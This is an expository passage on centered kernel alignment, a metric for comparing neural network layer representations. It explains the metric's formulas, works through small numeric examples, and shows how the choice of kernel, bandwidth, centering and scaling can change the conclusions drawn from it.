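# How kernel and preprocessing choices change conclusions drawn from centered kernel alignment

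## What centered kernel alignment measures and which choices it leaves open

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how similarly two neural networks, or two layers of one network, arrange the same set of inputs. A network processes each input in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one per artificial neuron. CKA compares two sets of these activations. A score of 1 means the two layers arrange the inputs identically, apart from rotation and overall size.

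Centered kernel alignment (CKA) comes from *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, in which Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) looked for a way to choose good similarity functions for classifiers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) then applied it to the internal representations of neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. In *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) count it among the most widely used metrics for comparing representations. But CKA is a family of calculations, and an analyst has to make about seven choices before drawing a conclusion. Papers often leave some of these choices unstated, and changing just one can change what the score appears to prove.

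### Why compare layers, and why neurons do not pair up

Researchers compare networks to study training dynamics, width and depth, supervised against unsupervised learning, and distillation, where one model learns to imitate another (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*). In neuroscience, initiatives such as BrainScore rate computational models by how well they align with neural recordings (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026, *Centered Kernel Distance*). A larger question is whether big models, trained separately, converge on a shared way of representing the world. Lu and colleagues argue that understanding such convergence would help people connect, transfer and interpret models.

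Comparing two layers neuron by neuron requires matching their neurons first, because the order of neurons is arbitrary. Shuffling a layer's neurons, and their outgoing weights to match, doesn't change the function the network computes. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting points, and the copies reached nearly the same accuracy (58.65 to 58.84 percent). They then paired each neuron with the most correlated neuron in the same layer of another copy. In the first layer, these correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. When a strict one-to-one pairing gave a neuron a different partner, the match was often much worse. Li and colleagues plausibly suggest that one network may use six neurons to cover the space of human faces and the other only five, which leaves the sixth without a counterpart.

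Neurons seem no easier to match across language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran a similar search across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. In one medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 percent) had counterparts whose correlation exceeded a baseline of randomly rotated neurons by more than 0.5. In a small model, 4.16 percent did. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff has no principled basis. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

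Groups of neurons may match across networks even where single neurons do not. Li and colleagues found some support for this in networks that shared low-dimensional subspaces but used different neurons as the axes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, searched for groups that span the same space in two networks and found less agreement than people generally expected. Kornblith and colleagues then proposed to stop comparing neurons.

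### From activations to a score

Centered kernel alignment compares how two networks relate the same inputs to one another. If one network places two photographs of dogs close together and a truck far away, we can check whether the other network does the same. This doesn't require matching neurons between the networks, and the networks can have different numbers of neurons.

Centered kernel alignment starts from the activations of two networks on the same $n$ inputs. These activations form two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, called representations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The matrices can have different numbers of columns, but each row must correspond to the same input in both.

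The next step is to score the similarity of every pair of inputs within each representation, using a function called the kernel. The scores form an $n$-by-$n$ table called the Gram matrix, $K$ for $X$ and $L$ for $Y$. The simplest kernel is the dot product of two rows, which gives $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$.

The next step is centering, which with the dot product means subtracting each neuron's mean activation. One can also center the Gram matrix $K$ directly by subtracting the row mean and column mean from each entry, then adding back the overall mean. This gives $HKH$, where $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. Cortes and colleagues showed that for any valid kernel this operation centers the features that the kernel uses implicitly.

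They also built a small example in which alignment is misleading without centering. All points labeled −1 sit at (−1, 0), all points labeled +1 sit at (1, 0), and the kernel is the dot product plus 1. A line separates the two groups perfectly, so the kernel's alignment with the labels should be 1. Centered alignment is 1 for any mix of the two groups, but uncentered alignment falls to 0.71 when the groups are equal in size.

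The overlap of the two centered tables is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of statistical independence:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

The trace looks forbidding, but it only multiplies the two centered tables entry by entry and adds up the products. HSIC alone makes a poor similarity score because it grows with the activations: double everything in $X$ and it quadruples. CKA divides that growth out. Write $s_{KL}$ for the HSIC of $K$ with $L$, and $s_{KK}$ and $s_{LL}$ for the HSIC of each table with itself. Then

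$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{s_{KL}}{\sqrt{s_{KK}}\,\sqrt{s_{LL}}}$$

Read each centered Gram matrix as one long vector, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two. For valid kernels the overlap cannot be negative, so this version of the score stays between 0 and 1. With the dot product and centered columns it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{lin}}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

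where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Up to a constant, the numerator is the sum of squared covariances between every neuron of $X$ and every neuron of $Y$.

A case with four inputs is small enough to do by hand. Layer $X$ has two neurons and layer $Y$ has one.

| Input | X, neuron 1 | X, neuron 2 | Y, neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 0 | 2 |
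| c | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every neuron has mean 1, so centering turns each 2 into 1 and each 0 into −1. The Gram matrices are

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&-2\\0&2&-2&0\\0&-2&2&0\\-2&0&0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The entrywise product of $K$ and $L$ has rows that each sum to 4, for a total of 16. The corresponding total is 32 for $K$ with itself and 16 for $L$ with itself. The factor $1/(n-1)^2$ cancels, so CKA is $16/\sqrt{32\times 16}\approx 0.71$. This value seems reasonable, since $X$ sorts the inputs by two attributes and $Y$ by only one of them.

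### Strong directions count for more

Linear CKA can also be rewritten in terms of principal components. A principal component is a direction of greatest remaining variance in a representation, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures the variance along it. Let $u_i$ be the unit vector that lists where the $n$ inputs fall along component $i$. Kornblith and colleagues showed that

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{lin}}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lambda^X_i\lambda^Y_j\,\langle u^X_i,u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^Y_j)^2}}$$

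CKA weights each pair of directions in proportion to the variance they explain. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, uses much the same sum without the eigenvalues, so low-variance directions count as much as high-variance ones.

How many directions really matter then depends on how evenly the variance spreads. The participation ratio (PR) puts a number on this:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

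The participation ratio (PR) equals 1 when one direction holds all the variance and $k$ when $k$ directions share it equally. In the small example, two directions share layer $X$'s variance equally, so its PR is 2.

A more realistic example, called the reference layer here, has 100 inputs whose centered activation vectors have an average squared length of 1 and a participation ratio of 25. The eigenvalues of its Gram matrix sum to 100 and their squares sum to $100^2/25 = 400$, so the matrix has norm 20. The layer could have 25 equal directions with eigenvalue 4, or a few stronger directions and a long tail of weaker ones. If two layers both have these statistics, the denominator of CKA is $20\times 20 = 400$, and an overlap of 200 between their Gram matrices gives a score of 0.5. These figures help in judging how large an unusual input or neuron must be to affect the score noticeably.

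### Three kernels and one bandwidth

Three kernels account for most of the published work discussed here.

| Kernel | Similarity of inputs $x$ and $x'$ | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x\cdot x'$ | angles and lengths |
| Cosine | $x\cdot x'/(\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert)$ | angles only |
| RBF (Gaussian) | $\exp\!\left(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2d^2)\right)$ | distances, mostly short ones when σ is small |

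The cosine kernel rescales each input's activation vector to length 1 and then applies the linear kernel. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026), a study of robot policies, computes it this way. An input with very large activations therefore has no more weight than any other. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) contrasts this with the linear kernel, where a handful of such inputs can dominate the Gram matrix.

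The RBF (radial basis function) kernel needs a distance scale, called the bandwidth. Kornblith and colleagues set it as a fraction of the median distance between inputs. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, writes this rule into the formula, where $d$ is the median distance in the representation and the bandwidth is σ times $d$. Similarity depends strongly on σ. Two inputs at exactly the median distance have a similarity of 0.46 when σ is 0.8, 0.04 when σ is 0.4, and about four millionths when σ is 0.2. Kornblith and colleagues tried all three values.

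The rule can still be applied in different ways. *MIRCID* (2026), a study of drug mechanisms, uses the median squared distance, which is equivalent to σ = 1, but computes it on the training data and then applies it to held-out samples.

Linear CKA became the default because Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, though not on their Transformer networks, and so reported the linear version. The linear kernel also has the advantage of not requiring a choice of bandwidth. They left open whether some other kernel would suit neural networks better. Later work has mostly followed them in using linear CKA. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) uses it as the primary measure and adds the RBF version as a robustness check, while *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses both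 in its main analysis. How much an RBF robustness check can detect depends on the kernel's bandwidth.

### What leaves the score unchanged, and what does not

Rotating or reflecting a layer's activations, or reordering its neurons, does not change CKA because these operations preserve the dot products and distances between inputs. Multiplying the whole representation by a constant does not change CKA either. For the RBF kernel, this holds only because the bandwidth scales with the median distance; with a fixed bandwidth, CKA would depend on the scale of the representation.

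Rescaling a single neuron, however, can change the score. In the four-input example, multiplying the first neuron of $X$ by 3 raises the score against $Y$ from 0.71 to 0.99, while multiplying the second neuron by 3 instead lowers it to 0.11. Neither change alters the information in the layer, since dividing by 3 undoes it.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity. Raghu and colleagues had argued in 2017 that a similarity score should not change under any invertible linear transformation, including stretching, because the next layer of a network can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues responded with three arguments.

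- A score with that much invariance breaks down for wide layers. Once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and its activations have full rank, such a score comes out the same for every layer. Some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than their training sets have examples.
- Training is sensitive to scale. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so a stretched representation leads to different learning.
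- Scale carries information. Networks trained on the CIFAR-10 image set from different random starts developed similar large principal components, and a score that discards scale cannot register that agreement.

The first answer is a theorem, while the third is an observation about particular networks and depends on the assumption that large activations are meaningful in the network being studied. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) formalizes the objection by showing that scaling or duplicating features changes their weight in linear CKA, so even networks that align exactly, in the weaker of the paper's senses, need not score high. In the four-input example, tripling the first neuron in one copy of layer $X$ and the second neuron in another copy lowers the score between the two copies to 0.22.

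Standardizing every neuron to equal variance first cancels single-neuron rescaling, but the score is then no longer invariant to rotation. For example, the version of $X$ with its first neuron tripled scores 0.71 against $Y$ after standardizing. Rotating it by 45 degrees before standardizing raises the score to 0.99, because both rotated neurons already have the same variance and standardizing leaves their relative scale unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a score invariant to both rotation and single-neuron rescaling must be invariant to every invertible linear transformation, because every such transformation is a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation.

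### The choices, in the order an analyst makes them

1. Inputs. Which data, how many examples, and what counts as one example? For a language model it might be a sentence or a single token. Kornblith and colleagues compared translation models on 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences.
2. Feature scaling. One can leave activations raw, standardize each neuron as *MIRCID* does, or bring each input to unit length. Reading the activations before or after a normalization step inside the network is a scaling decision too.
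3. Centering. For the linear kernel, centering the neurons and centering the Gram matrix come to the same thing. For the RBF kernel, centering the neurons changes nothing, since distances stay put, and only centering the Gram matrix has an effect. For the cosine kernel these are two separate decisions, because moving the origin changes the angles.
4. Kernel. Linear, cosine or RBF.
5. Bandwidth. This arises only for the RBF kernel: which multiple of the median distance, and a median over which data.
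6. Estimator. The plain HSIC formula, or a debiased one that removes the inflation from comparing each input with itself.
7. Summary over layers. One can report every pair of layers, an average, or the best match, and one can leave layers out. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* drops the first transformer block from its layer profiles because the scores there were unstable and unusually sensitive to normalization.

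Two options for each of these would already allow 96 different analyses of the same pair of networks.

### Three kinds of conclusion, and what would reverse them

Not every change in a CKA score is worth worrying about. It depends on what the researcher claimed.

Some claims rest on the value itself, such as the claim that two layers are similar because their CKA is 0.9. A low score under another defensible choice is enough to reverse such a claim, and so is a high chance level. If shuffling the pairing of inputs between $X$ and $Y$ still gives 0.9, the original score was not evidence of similarity.

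Other claims depend only on the order of the scores, for instance that model A resembles model B more than it resembles model C. A new kernel could halve every score without affecting such a claim, but a change of a few hundredths could overturn it by reversing the order. The order can reverse in the four-input example if $Y$ copies the first neuron of $X$ and a third layer, $Z$, copies the second. Tripling the first neuron of $X$ makes $X$ far more similar to $Y$ than to $Z$ (0.99 against 0.11). Tripling the second instead makes $X$ more similar to $Z$ by the same margin. After standardizing, $X$ is equally similar to both.

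The last group of claims rests on a pattern in a CKA heatmap, a grid that shows the score for every pair of layers. Kornblith and colleagues' heatmap of a convolutional network with eight times the usual depth showed more than half of the layers to be very similar to the last one, which suggested that the extra layers contributed little. As a check, they trained a simple classifier on each layer in turn, and its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes a related pattern called the block structure, a large square in the heatmap within which many consecutive layers appear nearly identical. A claim about a pattern can hold even when individual scores change a lot. It reverses when the pattern disappears under another reasonable choice, or when one appears where there was none before.

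## What mathematics says about the kernel, the bandwidth and centering

Checking a linear CKA result with an RBF kernel is only useful at bandwidths where the two kernels can give different results. As the bandwidth grows, RBF CKA approaches linear CKA on any data, so agreement at a very wide bandwidth is not evidence that the result is robust. As the bandwidth shrinks, RBF CKA approaches 1 for any two representations, provided neither maps two inputs to the same point, so a high score at a very narrow bandwidth is not evidence that the networks are similar.

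### A very wide bandwidth gives back linear CKA

Alvarez (2022), in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proved that Gaussian CKA converges to linear CKA as the bandwidth grows. The proof is short and relies mainly on the series for the exponential function.

Let $s_{ij}=\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/d^2$ be the squared distance between inputs $i$ and $j$, with the median distance $d$ as the unit. The RBF similarity of the two inputs is $e^{-s_{ij}/2\sigma^2}$. When σ is large the exponent is small, and for small $u$ we have $e^{-u}\approx 1-u$. So

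$$K_{ij}=1-\frac{s_{ij}}{2\sigma^2}+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^4}\right)$$

where the last term stands for a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sigma^4$.

The 1 is the same in every entry of the table, so centering removes it. Without centering, the entries would all approach 1 as σ grows, because the other terms shrink toward zero.

What remains after centering is a table of squared distances, multiplied by a negative constant. But squared distances and dot products are closely related:

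$$-\tfrac12\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2 = x_i\cdot x_j-\tfrac12\lVert x_i\rVert^2-\tfrac12\lVert x_j\rVert^2$$

The second term on the right is constant along row $i$, and the third is constant down column $j$. Centering removes both. The centered table of $-\tfrac12\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$ is therefore exactly the centered linear Gram matrix, with no approximation. Putting the steps together,

$$HK_{\mathrm{RBF}}H=\frac{1}{\sigma^2d^2}\left(HXX^\top H+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)\right)$$

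CKA does not depend on the constant factor multiplying the kernel, so when the bandwidth $\sigma$ is large, RBF CKA equals linear CKA plus an error of order $1/\sigma^2$. Doubling the bandwidth then cuts the gap to about a quarter. The result also holds when both representations use RBF kernels, since one can widen the two bandwidths one after the other.

RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth grows, as an example with three inputs shows. Suppose layer $X$ has a single neuron with activations 0, 1 and 10, and layer $Y$ has a single neuron with activations 0, 9 and 10. In both layers the distances between inputs are 1, 9 and 10, so the median distance is 9. Linear CKA is 0.42. RBF CKA is lower by 0.036 when the bandwidth equals the median distance, by 0.010 when it is twice the median and by 0.0025 when it is four times the median.

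### How wide is wide

The approximation $e^{-u}\approx 1-u$ has to hold for every pair of inputs, including the pair that lies farthest apart. Alvarez therefore introduced the eccentricity ρ, the largest distance between any two inputs divided by the median distance. (With two representations, ρ is the larger of the two values.) No exponent exceeds $\rho^2/2\sigma^2$. If σ is at least half of ρ, no exponent exceeds 2, and the error in each entry is then at most $u^2/2$. Following these errors through the formula for CKA gives

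$$\left|\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{RBF}}-\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{lin}}\right|\le C\left(\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

The constant $C$ does not depend on the representations, but the proof gives no value for it, so an analyst can't use the bound to show that the gap at, say, σ = 3 is below 0.01. The bound does show that a bandwidth should be considered wide when it is large compared with ρ, and that being large compared with the median distance is not enough.

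Eccentricity is at least 1 and tends to be close to 1 in high-dimensional data. A squared distance in many dimensions is the sum of many separate contributions whose variations mostly cancel, so most pairs of points are about the same distance apart. The exponential curve is almost a straight line over such a narrow range, so RBF similarity is nearly a linear function of squared distance. Centering turns that function into the linear Gram matrix.

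The diagonal entries of the kernel matrix are an exception, because each input is at distance zero from itself, far from the range of the other distances, and its similarity to itself is exactly 1. This raises the score. Suppose two layers like the reference layer from the previous section (100 inputs, average squared length 1, participation ratio 25) have a linear CKA of 0.5. The first-order estimate of their RBF CKA is then about 0.57 for σ = 1 and 0.52 for σ = 2, and nearly all of the increase comes from the diagonal.

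Statisticians have found a similar effect in tests of independence. *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* (2019) studies distance covariance, a close relative of HSIC. In low dimensions, distance covariance can detect any kind of dependence. When the dimension is high relative to the sample size, its sample value reduces approximately to ordinary covariances, which detect only linear dependence. A comparison that uses a nonlinear kernel may therefore still be effectively linear.

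However, if most of a layer's variance lies along one or two directions, the distances vary as they would in one or two dimensions, even if the layer has many neurons.

### What happened in trained networks

Alvarez tested the theory on 12 public datasets, six for classification and six for regression, with between 108 and 5,620 examples each. The networks were small and fully connected, with two hidden layers. The first layer had between 16 and 1,024 neurons, and the second had a quarter as many. For each dataset and width, Alvarez trained 50 networks from different random initializations and compared their two hidden layers, using the linear kernel and RBF kernels with σ from 1/16 to 256.

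The table shows the typical gap between RBF and linear CKA, as a percentage of linear CKA, for five of the datasets when the first layer had 128 neurons.

| Dataset | ρ | Gap at σ = 0.25 | Gap at σ = 1 | Gap at σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dna | 2.5 | 73% | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| splice | 3.0 | 49% | 0.7% | 0.08% |
| tic-tac-toe | 2.4 | 14% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| wdbc | 10.6 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| balloon | 18.5 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

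Several classification datasets had gaps above 20 percent at σ = 0.25 or below, and the dna dataset had gaps above 70 percent when the first layer had at least 128 neurons. From σ = 1 upward, no two-layer network's average gap reached 10 percent. Beyond σ = ρ, the gap was about 1 percent or less.

To measure where the predicted behavior begins, Alvarez found the smallest bandwidth beyond which the gap stayed close to the $1/\sigma^2$ line. This onset had a correlation of 0.85 with ρ across datasets and widths. But ρ is a poor predictor of the gap's size at small bandwidths. The dna networks had some of the lowest values of ρ and the largest gaps, while wdbc had a ρ above 10 and hardly any gap. A high ρ means only that the kernels' CKA values can differ over a wider range of bandwidths.

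A few inputs can also determine ρ, because it depends on a maximum. In most of the regression datasets, ρ fell or stayed roughly constant as networks widened, as one would expect if distances even out in high dimensions. But on the balloon dataset it rose from 14.6 in the narrowest networks to 25.2 in the widest. Alvarez traced this to eight of the 2,001 examples, which had unusually low values and moved farther from the rest in the deeper layer as the network widened. Alvarez suggests trying a high percentile in place of the maximum, which would make ρ less sensitive to a few inputs.

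Gaps were sometimes much larger in networks with three hidden layers (128, 32 and 8 neurons), where Alvarez compared the first layer with the third. On tic-tac-toe the typical gap was 44 percent at σ = 1. At σ = 1/16, RBF CKA was about eight times linear CKA. Since no score can exceed 1, linear CKA must have been about 0.12 or lower, so the two layers looked quite different under the linear kernel and could have looked nearly identical under the RBF kernel. These are tiny networks trained on tabular data, and the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to large image or language models, though the theorem applies to activations from any source.

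### The geometry behind the limit

Alvarez (2026) explains why CKA behaves this way. Using any valid kernel is equivalent to mapping the inputs into a new space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, and taking dot products there. Alvarez showed that as the bandwidth grows, the RBF kernel's space approaches a uniformly shrunken copy of the original space. After rescaling, the error in any distance, as a share of the largest distance in the data, is at most about $(\rho/\sigma)^2\eta$, where η is the largest distance divided by the smallest nonzero one. Angles converge as well. Any method that relies only on distances and angles in the kernel's space should therefore approach its linear version. Alvarez proved this for kernel PCA, which finds principal components in that space.

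The experiments this time used the raw features of 30 datasets and no networks, with ρ ranging from 1.15 to 1,806. The onset of convergence for distances was again close to ρ, which accounted for 96 percent of the variation in onset on logarithmic scales. In the four most eccentric datasets, all with ρ above 250, convergence had not begun at σ = 128, the widest bandwidth Alvarez could compute reliably, so a wide enough bandwidth is impractical for data like these.

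The link between eccentricity and onset was weaker for the minor principal components. Eccentricity accounted for 92 percent of the variation in onset for the top component, but only 47 percent for the top five together. This matters less for CKA than it might for other methods, because CKA gives most of its weight to the strongest directions.

Alvarez recommends choosing σ below ρ to leave room for nonlinear behavior. Kornblith and colleagues' values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 all satisfy this recommendation because ρ is never below 1, and so does the common choice of σ = 1. The agreement that Kornblith and colleagues found between linear and RBF kernels in most of their experiments therefore did not follow from the theorem. But satisfying the recommendation does not ensure that the two kernels can be told apart. With σ = 1, Alvarez's two-layer networks had nearly the same score under either kernel,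 so a robustness check at that bandwidth would have been unlikely to fail.

### A very narrow bandwidth makes everything look alike

One might respond by making the bandwidth as small as possible. Unfortunately this leads to the opposite problem.

As σ approaches zero, $e^{-s_{ij}/2\sigma^2}$ approaches zero for any two distinct inputs, while each input's similarity to itself stays at 1. The Gram matrix becomes the identity matrix $I$, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This happens in both representations, whatever they contain. Centering turns the identity into $HIH=H$, and so

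$$\mathrm{CKA}\to\frac{\mathrm{tr}(HH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(HH)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(HH)}}=1$$

Both tables then record only that every input resembles itself and nothing else. The three-input example shows how the score gets there.

| σ | RBF similarity at the median distance | CKA of X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 10⁻⁸⁰ | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | below 10⁻²¹ | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.000004 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.044 | 0.31 |
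| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| linear kernel | – | 0.42 |

The layers differ because $X$ puts the second input next to the first, while $Y$ puts it next to the third. But the score at σ = 0.05 is 0.995, so it would support a claim that the layers are similar. The score at σ = 0.4 would not.

At σ = 0.2, the score almost exactly matches linear CKA, but only because the curve passes through that value as it rises to 1. An analyst who tried only σ = 0.2 would conclude that the kernel makes no difference here. Trying several bandwidths would show that the match is a coincidence.

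*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* encountered the narrow-bandwidth limit when comparing vision models with language models. With a bandwidth of 0.1 (a plain distance in the paper's formula, not a multiple of the median), it reports raw RBF scores near 1.0, but no significant alignment after comparison with the scores produced by chance alone. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* found that kernel choice also changes the heatmaps of trained networks, though a few extreme inputs play a large part there.

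How soon the diagonal dominates the score depends on the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the centered identity has a sum of squares of 99. If the 9,900 off-diagonal entries vary around their mean by about 0.01, they add only about 1 to that sum, so nearly all of the score comes from the diagonal. With 10,000 inputs and the same variation, the diagonal and off-diagonal contributions would be about equal, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs.

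More data can therefore rescue a narrow bandwidth, at least in principle. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, studied inputs that fill a smooth surface ever more densely while the bandwidth shrinks. In this limit each input always keeps some close neighbors, and RBF CKA does not collapse to 1. It becomes proportional to

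$$\int\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det\bar G(p)}}\,dp$$

where $\bar G(p)$ is the average of two matrices that describe how each network stretches the surface around the point $p$. The score then reflects local geometry.

The collapse to 1 thus happens because there are too few inputs for the bandwidth. Preventing it can require a very large number of inputs. On a surface with $m$ dimensions, halving the bandwidth requires $2^m$ times as many inputs to keep the same number of neighbors within the bandwidth, which is 1,024 times as many for ten dimensions.

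A debiased estimator would also avoid the automatic score of 1, because it leaves out the diagonal. But a very narrow bandwidth would still be uninformative. The similarities shrink at very different rates as the bandwidth narrows, so the result would depend on the few closest pairs of inputs.

### Why centering is not optional

Centering did much of the work in the wide-bandwidth proof, and the result fails without it. Alvarez gives an example with only two inputs:

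$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Without centering, the linear kernel gives an alignment of $3/\sqrt{14}\approx 0.80$. The RBF kernel gives exactly 1 at every bandwidth, because each representation contains just one distance and the median rule rescales both to the same value. The two kernels therefore give different values however wide the bandwidth is. With centering, both give 1.

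Uncentered RBF alignment generally can't distinguish representations at very narrow or very wide bandwidths. As the bandwidth narrows, both Gram matrices approach the identity, and as it widens, every entry of both matrices approaches 1. In either case, the alignment between any two representations approaches 1.

Linear alignment has a similar weakness when the activations are far from zero on average, as they can easily be in a layer whose activations are never negative. Take two copies of the reference layer that share no structure at all, so that their centered Gram matrices have an overlap of zero. Now give each layer a mean activation vector of length 1, about as long as a typical deviation from it, and let it point in a direction along which the inputs don't vary. The mean adds 1 to every entry of the 100-by-100 Gram matrix. This adds 10,000 to the overlap and 10,000 to each matrix's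 sum of squares, which was 400. The uncentered score is

$$\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}000+400}\approx 0.96$$

Two layers with randomly paired inputs would score slightly higher, about 0.97, because their centered matrices would overlap a little by chance. Even if the mean were half as long, two layers without shared structure would score 0.61. All of this similarity comes from both layers having a nonzero mean, and with centering, the layers that share no structure score 0.

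Cortes and colleagues tested centering on real data, for a different purpose. They wanted to use the alignment between a kernel and the correct labels to predict the accuracy of a classifier or regression model using that kernel. On each of five datasets, they computed the correlation between alignment and accuracy across many kernels.

| Dataset | Centered | Uncentered |
|---|---|---|
| kinematics | 0.96 | 0.86 |
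| ionosphere | 0.998 | 0.984 |
| german | 0.944 | 0.939 |
| spambase | 0.992 | 0.989 |
| splice | 0.95 | −0.45 |

Centering did better on every dataset, though on three of the five the difference was tiny. On the splice dataset, kernels with higher uncentered alignment tended to be less accurate, and centering reversed this. These experiments compare kernels with labels rather than networks with each other, so they support centering in CKA only indirectly, and the algebra is a stronger argument for it.

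The kind of centering also matters. Computing the ordinary correlation between the entries of two Gram matrices subtracts a single overall mean from each matrix. Cortes and colleagues point out that this does not center the underlying features. For example, if the entries in one row are all unusually large, they remain so relative to the rest of the matrix.

### The same calculation under another name

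Neuroscientists have their own method for comparing representations, called representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each system, they make a table of the distance between the neural responses to each pair of stimuli, rather than a table of similarities, and then compare the two systems' tables. RSA and CKA developed in separate fields, and in their usual forms they give different numbers.

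Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that the real difference is centering. Every kernel defines a squared distance,

$$D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$$

and centering removes the first two terms, as it did in the wide-bandwidth proof. This leaves $HDH=-2HKH$. The factor of −2 cancels when one takes the cosine between two such tables. Linear CKA is therefore identical to RSA with squared Euclidean distances, provided that the analyst centers the distance tables and compares them by cosine. Variants of RSA that use rank correlation fall outside this result.

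A study that reports both linear CKA and this version of RSA has run the same analysis twice, so their agreement adds no support. Xiong and colleagues use the same equivalence for their centered kernel distance, which measures the distance between two centered Gram matrices instead of the angle between them. This measure is proportional to the distance between the centered tables of squared distances.

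The equivalence extends to nonlinear kernels. For the RBF kernel $k$, the squared distance becomes $2-2k(x,x')$, which grows with the ordinary distance at first and then levels off at 2. RBF CKA is thus a form of RSA that preserves small distances and treats all large ones as equal. With a very narrow bandwidth, every pair of distinct inputs counts as far apart, so all distance tables look the same.

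Without centering, RSA can give a positive similarity score when CKA is 0. Suppose one neuron responds to three stimuli with 1, −1 and 0, and a neuron in another system responds with 1, 1 and −2. The responses are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0. The squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in the first system and 0, 9 and 9 in the second, and the uncentered RSA score, which is the cosine between these lists, is 1/3. According to Williams, no arrangement of three points in a plane gives a lower uncentered score. Williams suggests that a minimum above 0 is undesirable, but leaves open whether RSA should always include centering.

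## Why a few large directions or extreme inputs can decide the score

Linear CKA gives most of the weight to directions with unusually large variance, so two layers can score above 0.9 while sharing less than a tenth of their variance. A single input with large enough activations can have the same effect, because it creates a high-variance direction of its own. Centering doesn't correct for this, since it removes only the similarity due to the layers' means.

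### Why variance counts twice

The first section gave a formula for linear CKA in terms of principal components. To derive it, write each centered Gram matrix as a sum with one term per component. (In this section, $K$ and $L$ stand for the centered matrices.)

$$K=\sum_i\lambda^X_i\,u^X_i(u^X_i)^\top,\qquad L=\sum_j\lambda^Y_j\,u^Y_j(u^Y_j)^\top$$

The overlap $\mathrm{tr}(KL)$ multiplies every term of one sum by every term of the other, and each pair of components contributes

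$$\lambda^X_i\,\lambda^Y_j\,\langle u^X_i,u^Y_j\rangle^2$$

The last factor is the squared correlation between the inputs' positions along the two components. Within a single layer, different components are uncorrelated, so the overlap of $K$ with itself is $\sum_i(\lambda^X_i)^2$. Dividing the overlap by the square roots of the two self-overlaps gives the formula.

A component that both layers share contributes the product of its eigenvalues in the two layers. If its variance is ten times as large in both layers, it counts 100 times as much.

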